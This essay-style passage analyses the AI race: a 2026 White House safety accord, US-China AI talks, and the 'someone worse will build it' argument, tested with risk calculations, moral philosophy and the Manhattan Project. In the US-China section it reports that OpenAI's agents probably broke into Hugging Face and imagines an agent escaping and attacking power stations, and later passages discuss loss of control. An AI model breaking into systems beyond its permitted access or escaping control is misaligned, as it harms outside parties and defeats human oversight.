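On 29 September 2026, after a run of serious safety failures, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

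Each company agreed to four layers of checks: technical controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

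The Accord could give staff a little more time to be heard. At Boeing, objections to the 737 MAX's flight software never reached the project engineer who approved it, and a report to a board committee might help get such objections through. But none of the four layers sets a minimum testing period, so a company that tests for three months can still lose to one that tests for three weeks. The FDA's two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines protected careful companies because it applied to all their rivals too. For a similar reason, Gan expects that the Accord will not slow the race.

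The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 December to form the internal team and hire an auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the Accord's auditors had to be in place. If the January standards are shared and include time for testing, the Accord could begin to affect the race.

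Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October, led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps leading the world in AI, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Officials with that task may find it hard to support a delay, as NASA's managers did when they were responsible for both safety and the launch schedule.

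### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI in late September, after a summit at the White House. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the subject "SI" and the Chinese call it "AI". Both governments promise to discuss risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting incidents.

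A direct channel between rival governments could give leaders more time in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. At that speed, a question and its answer would take a whole day. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct line in 1963. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel works only if someone answers honestly, and a government may not yet know what its own companies' systems have done. OpenAI took several days to discover that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

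The dialogue might eventually affect development too. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help each side recognize a dangerous model and later become the basis for a common standard, but they don't by themselves assure either side that the other will wait for the test results.

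Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, which leaves little room for a binding limit on speed. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

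A promise to involve a human also doesn't specify how long that person will have to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon memo calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In White and colleagues' experiments, people were much more likely to accept a default when they were short of time. An officer with a few seconds to accept or reject a target could accept the machine's recommendation in the same way.

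## The argument that someone worse will do it

Presidents, generals and chief executives who refuse to slow down often say that if they did, someone worse would go ahead. The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whatever we do.
2. We would build it more safely than they would.
3. Joining in won't make the race itself more dangerous.

If all three are true, even people who fear a technology have a reason to build it. Several founders of AI companies have reasoned this way.

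### The argument in the leaders' own words

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware quotes Musk's similar fear that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's DeepMind laboratory, "could create an AGI dictatorship". OpenAI began about six months after Altman's email.

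Altman assumed that AI was coming and that Google was the wrong company to build it. He didn't discuss how Google might respond to a new rival.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more technical reason for building powerful models. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier can't study the problems and methods that matter most. Anthropic admitted that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

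In September 2026, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He said Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He called for pacing on the condition that China not overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the odds depend on how developers build it, and that this matters a great deal when many developers are able to build it.

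Other leaders talk mainly about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Neither man claims in these remarks to be more careful than his rivals, so the remarks are weaker arguments for anyone whose main concern is safety.

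A "worse" rival may be more careless, or it may intend to use the technology for bad ends. Better safety research could help a careless rival that adopts the results, but it could also make AI more useful to a rival that wants to oppress people.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to build a dangerous system. If it stays out, a rival will build the system with a probability of 0.8, and the rival's system has a 0.30 chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is

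0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24.

If the laboratory enters, somebody will certainly build the system. The laboratory wins half the time, and its own system has only a 0.10 chance of causing a disaster. The total is then

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

Entering lowers the risk by four percentage points. But if the extra rivalry makes both sides cut corners, and each system's risk rises by 0.05, the total becomes

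0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.25,

and the laboratory would have done better to stay out. The argument is also sensitive to the other numbers. The table starts from the version without extra rivalry and changes one number at a time:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Entering no longer lowers the risk if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival builds if the laboratory stays out | 80% | below 67% |
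| Chance that the laboratory wins | 50% | below 30% |
| Risk from the laboratory's system | 10% | above 18% |
| Risk from the rival's system | 30% | below 17% |
| Risk that the rivalry adds to each system | 0 | above 4 percentage points |

A laboratory that estimates its own risk at 10 percent when it is really 20 percent will therefore enter when it should have stayed out. But if its example makes the rival more careful, as Amodei hopes, entering helps more than in the first calculation. Lowering the rival's risk from 30 to 25 percent would bring the total risk down to 17.5 percent.

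The example leaves out the benefits of AI. With the extra rivalry, entering raises the chance of a disaster from 24 to 25 percent, but it also raises the chance that somebody builds the system without a disaster from 56 to 75 percent. Someone who expects great benefits might accept the added risk, but arguing that AI is worth the risk is different from arguing that someone worse will build it.

### George the chemist

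Philosophers discussed this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with poor health and small children who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. But if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objection and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

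Utilitarians judge acts by their results, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong, and he objected even more to how easily they reached the answer. In his view, each person is specially responsible for their own actions, rather than for other people's. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and utilitarians ask him to set it aside because of what another chemist would do.

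One reply is that George's integrity matters less than the lives of the people the weapons might kill, which is a strong reply if he can be confident that taking the job would save them. But George would reduce the danger by working without enthusiasm. An AI company that joins the race to be the careful competitor can't do the same, because it will lose its influence unless it builds powerful systems about as fast as the others do.

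Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the argument. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he accepted that if refusing really changes nothing, the consequences give no reason to refuse. He suspected that people who refuse anyway, only to avoid doing wrong themselves, care too much about their own virtue. But he warned that people often overlook effects of their choices, including influence on other people and harms too small to notice.

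In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits come to a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim that he harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even if nobody could perceive it in any one bowl.

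Laboratories in a race can make the same mistake as the bandits. If five new laboratories each add one percentage point to everybody's risk, each stays below the example's four-point limit, but their combined five points exceed it.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit held that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each keep racing whatever the other two did, all three could say that stopping would make no difference. On Parfit's view, that wouldn't excuse them if they could avoid the danger by all stopping.

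Another of Parfit's cases favours the laboratories. X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should save that person. The poisoned man's death is already certain when Y acts, and X alone is responsible for it. A laboratory is in Y's position only if its rival's decision is equally settled. In a real race, the rival is usually still deciding and watching what the laboratory does.

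### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which Altman took as his model, began partly out of fear that someone worse would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

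Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, thought the Allies needed a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. He joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944. By 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, but the Allies didn't know that, and starting the project was reasonable on the evidence they had.

In November 1944, the United States got much better evidence about Germany's progress when an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. Some officials wanted more proof, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos never saw the papers.

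Rotblat learned from James Chadwick, who led the British team, that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

In a 1985 essay about his departure, Rotblat explained why others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some scientists hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing 40 years later and had reason to think well of his own choice. But Robert Wilson, a physicist who stayed, later said that it had not occurred to him to leave when Germany surrendered.

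After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists worked even harder to finish the bomb, which they tested in July. Ending the war with Japan may have been a good enough reason to continue, but it was a different reason that needed its own justification, because Japan had no bomb project that could have won a race.

The Manhattan Project also affected the Soviet Union, which few people had thought of as a competitor. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Spies, including Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, later passed American designs to Moscow. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority. The Soviets already had some interest in nuclear weapons, but the American project gave them a rival to catch and much of the knowledge they needed.

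### A careful leader in the AI race

The best-known case for an American race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would be decisive in war and that the free world's survival would depend on beating China to it. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, while one only weeks ahead couldn't. To keep such a lead, he wanted American laboratories to protect their models from theft.

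This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present another argument for Aschenbrenner's side before criticizing it. Safety researchers may need powerful systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down could also slow safety research.

They give two replies. First, if racing doubles the pace, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one arrives. Second, addressing several of the dangers they list, such as a war to stop a rival's project or the deliberate misuse of an obedient AI, requires laws and treaties, which take time however clever the models become.

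*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses Aschenbrenner's own assumptions to argue against a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other country, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the models, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack. An out-of-control system that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. Even if everything worked, a few people in Washington or at one company would have enormous power over other Americans, so the claim that "we would build it more safely" depends on whoever holds those positions later.

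A supporter of racing could answer that superintelligence might be very useful in war without being decisive. China would then have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race, because coming second would not be a catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing seems rational. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, which could mean human extinction, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Chinese domination is as bad as losing control, the United States should build. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, building makes sense only if Chinese domination is at least 44 percent as bad as losing control.

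Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and said it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The project's physicists went ahead after calculating that the explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable calculation.

### Would the rival stop?

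Critics of racing also disagree with its supporters about how a rival would respond to restraint. Katzke and Futerman think that two well-informed countries would each prefer to hold back as long as the other did. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

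Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less favourable numbers. Both countries get 3 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it still gets 3 and the other gets nothing. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only if a country is certain its rival will hold back. If there is any chance the rival will race, racing still gives the better average result with these numbers.

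Their case therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 70 percent chance of holding back if the country does, but only a 20 percent chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A country that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race whatever the country does, because they consider that unrealistic.

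Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before two self-interested countries would agree to pause. A country that races and wins has an assumed 15 percent chance of losing control, while a country that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these results when small advantages matter a lot:

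| Cost of losing control | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, and neither would race even if the other did |

If small advantages matter less, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. But in these formulas, countries that pause still build a perfectly safe superintelligence later, and one of them wins the prize. A permanent moratorium, with no superintelligence ever built, would be less attractive. If such a moratorium were worth nothing to either country, each would be tempted to break it unless the harm from losing control were at least 5.7.

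Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The four critiques discussed here aren't independent of one another, since Leonard Dung co-wrote three of them. Two of Roussel's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

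The claim that the technology will come anyway has to be judged separately for countries and companies. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and its published plans fit that view. An AI company, by contrast, can see several rivals already building the technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable. He is right about the industry as a whole, but if Anthropic had closed in 2026 without any new law, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have carried on.

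For companies, the argument's weaker claim is that joining the race doesn't make it worse. Altman and Musk started OpenAI to counter Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023, saying that an AI that seeks the truth might be the best path to safety. Each company gave the others one more rival to beat. The companies also sometimes influenced one another for the better. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The overall effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed with fewer laboratories.

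### Why every rival can believe it

Suppose two laboratories are building systems that each have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but each laboratory sincerely believes its own risk is 10 percent and its rival's is 30 percent. Using the numbers from the first example, each concludes that entering would lower the total risk from 24 to 20 percent. In fact, entering raises it from 16 to 20 percent, even if the rivalry adds no danger.

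People make this type of mistake even when they are paid to be accurate. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same documents and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close. Participants who knew their side before reading disagreed by nearly $19,000 on average, each guessing in their own side's favour. Among those who learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. AI researchers are in a similar position to the first group, because they read almost all the evidence about a rival's safety after they have chosen a side.

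The decision to enter also selects for overconfidence. If ten equally careful groups each have an independent 20 percent chance of overrating their own safety enough to enter, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will enter. Outsiders will then see a laboratory that sincerely believes it is the safest.

Leaders may see the flaw in this argument when someone else makes it. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to a structure that would have given Musk control of the company. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", they wrote in an email listed in The Tech Emails Files. They shared that concern, and for the same reason they didn't want Musk to be able to become a dictator himself.

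Countries can mistrust each other in the same way. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A Chinese official who believes this could argue just as sincerely that China must keep building AI because otherwise someone worse will control it.

### Signs of a self-serving belief

A leader can profit from a belief that is still true. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. But a company in that position could gain from racing, which would bring in more money, or from a slowdown, which might protect its lead. Its financial interest is a reason to check the argument more carefully, and the leader's behaviour offers better evidence:

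| What to look for | If the belief follows the evidence | If the belief is self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| The rival turns out to be weaker than expected | The leader slows down | The leader finds another rival or another reason |
| Claims to be the safest | Outsiders can test them and publish the results | Only the leader's own staff can judge them |
| Where the leader uses the argument | On decisions where delay would help a more dangerous rival | Against any costly rule |
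| Rules that would slow everyone | The leader supports them | The leader supports only those that hurt rivals |

One test of this argument is whether the people making it stop when the rival is no longer a threat. The Manhattan Project did badly on this test, since its leaders kept going after they learned that Germany had no bomb. Predictions about rivals can also be checked later. For example, the Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans feared in the late 1950s turned out not to exist. If a leader keeps overestimating competitors and never underestimates them, the errors probably aren't random.

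OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against limits on training AI with copyrighted material, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Losing that material might have slowed American companies, but the dispute had little to do with which country would build AI more safely. An argument deserves less trust when it always supports what the company making it already wanted.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept the first Claude private, giving up a chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT, as one would expect of a company worried about speeding up the race. It has also let in outside evaluators, which could expose a false claim to be safer than its rivals, provided the evaluators can publish their findings. But it dropped its pledge to pause, and it supports chip controls that would slow Chinese rivals more than Anthropic.

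A laboratory could test its claim to be safer by giving outside experts its safety evidence and a rival's with the company names removed. If the experts couldn't tell which was better, the laboratory would have little basis for claiming it should be the one to build. It could also announce in advance what would change its mind. In 2023, Anthropic said that if safety proved close to impossible, it might focus on safety research and halting AI progress, but it warned that the signs could be "sudden and hard to spot". A company that hasn't named some of those signs beforehand will have to recognize them while it has billions of dollars at stake and its rivals are still building.
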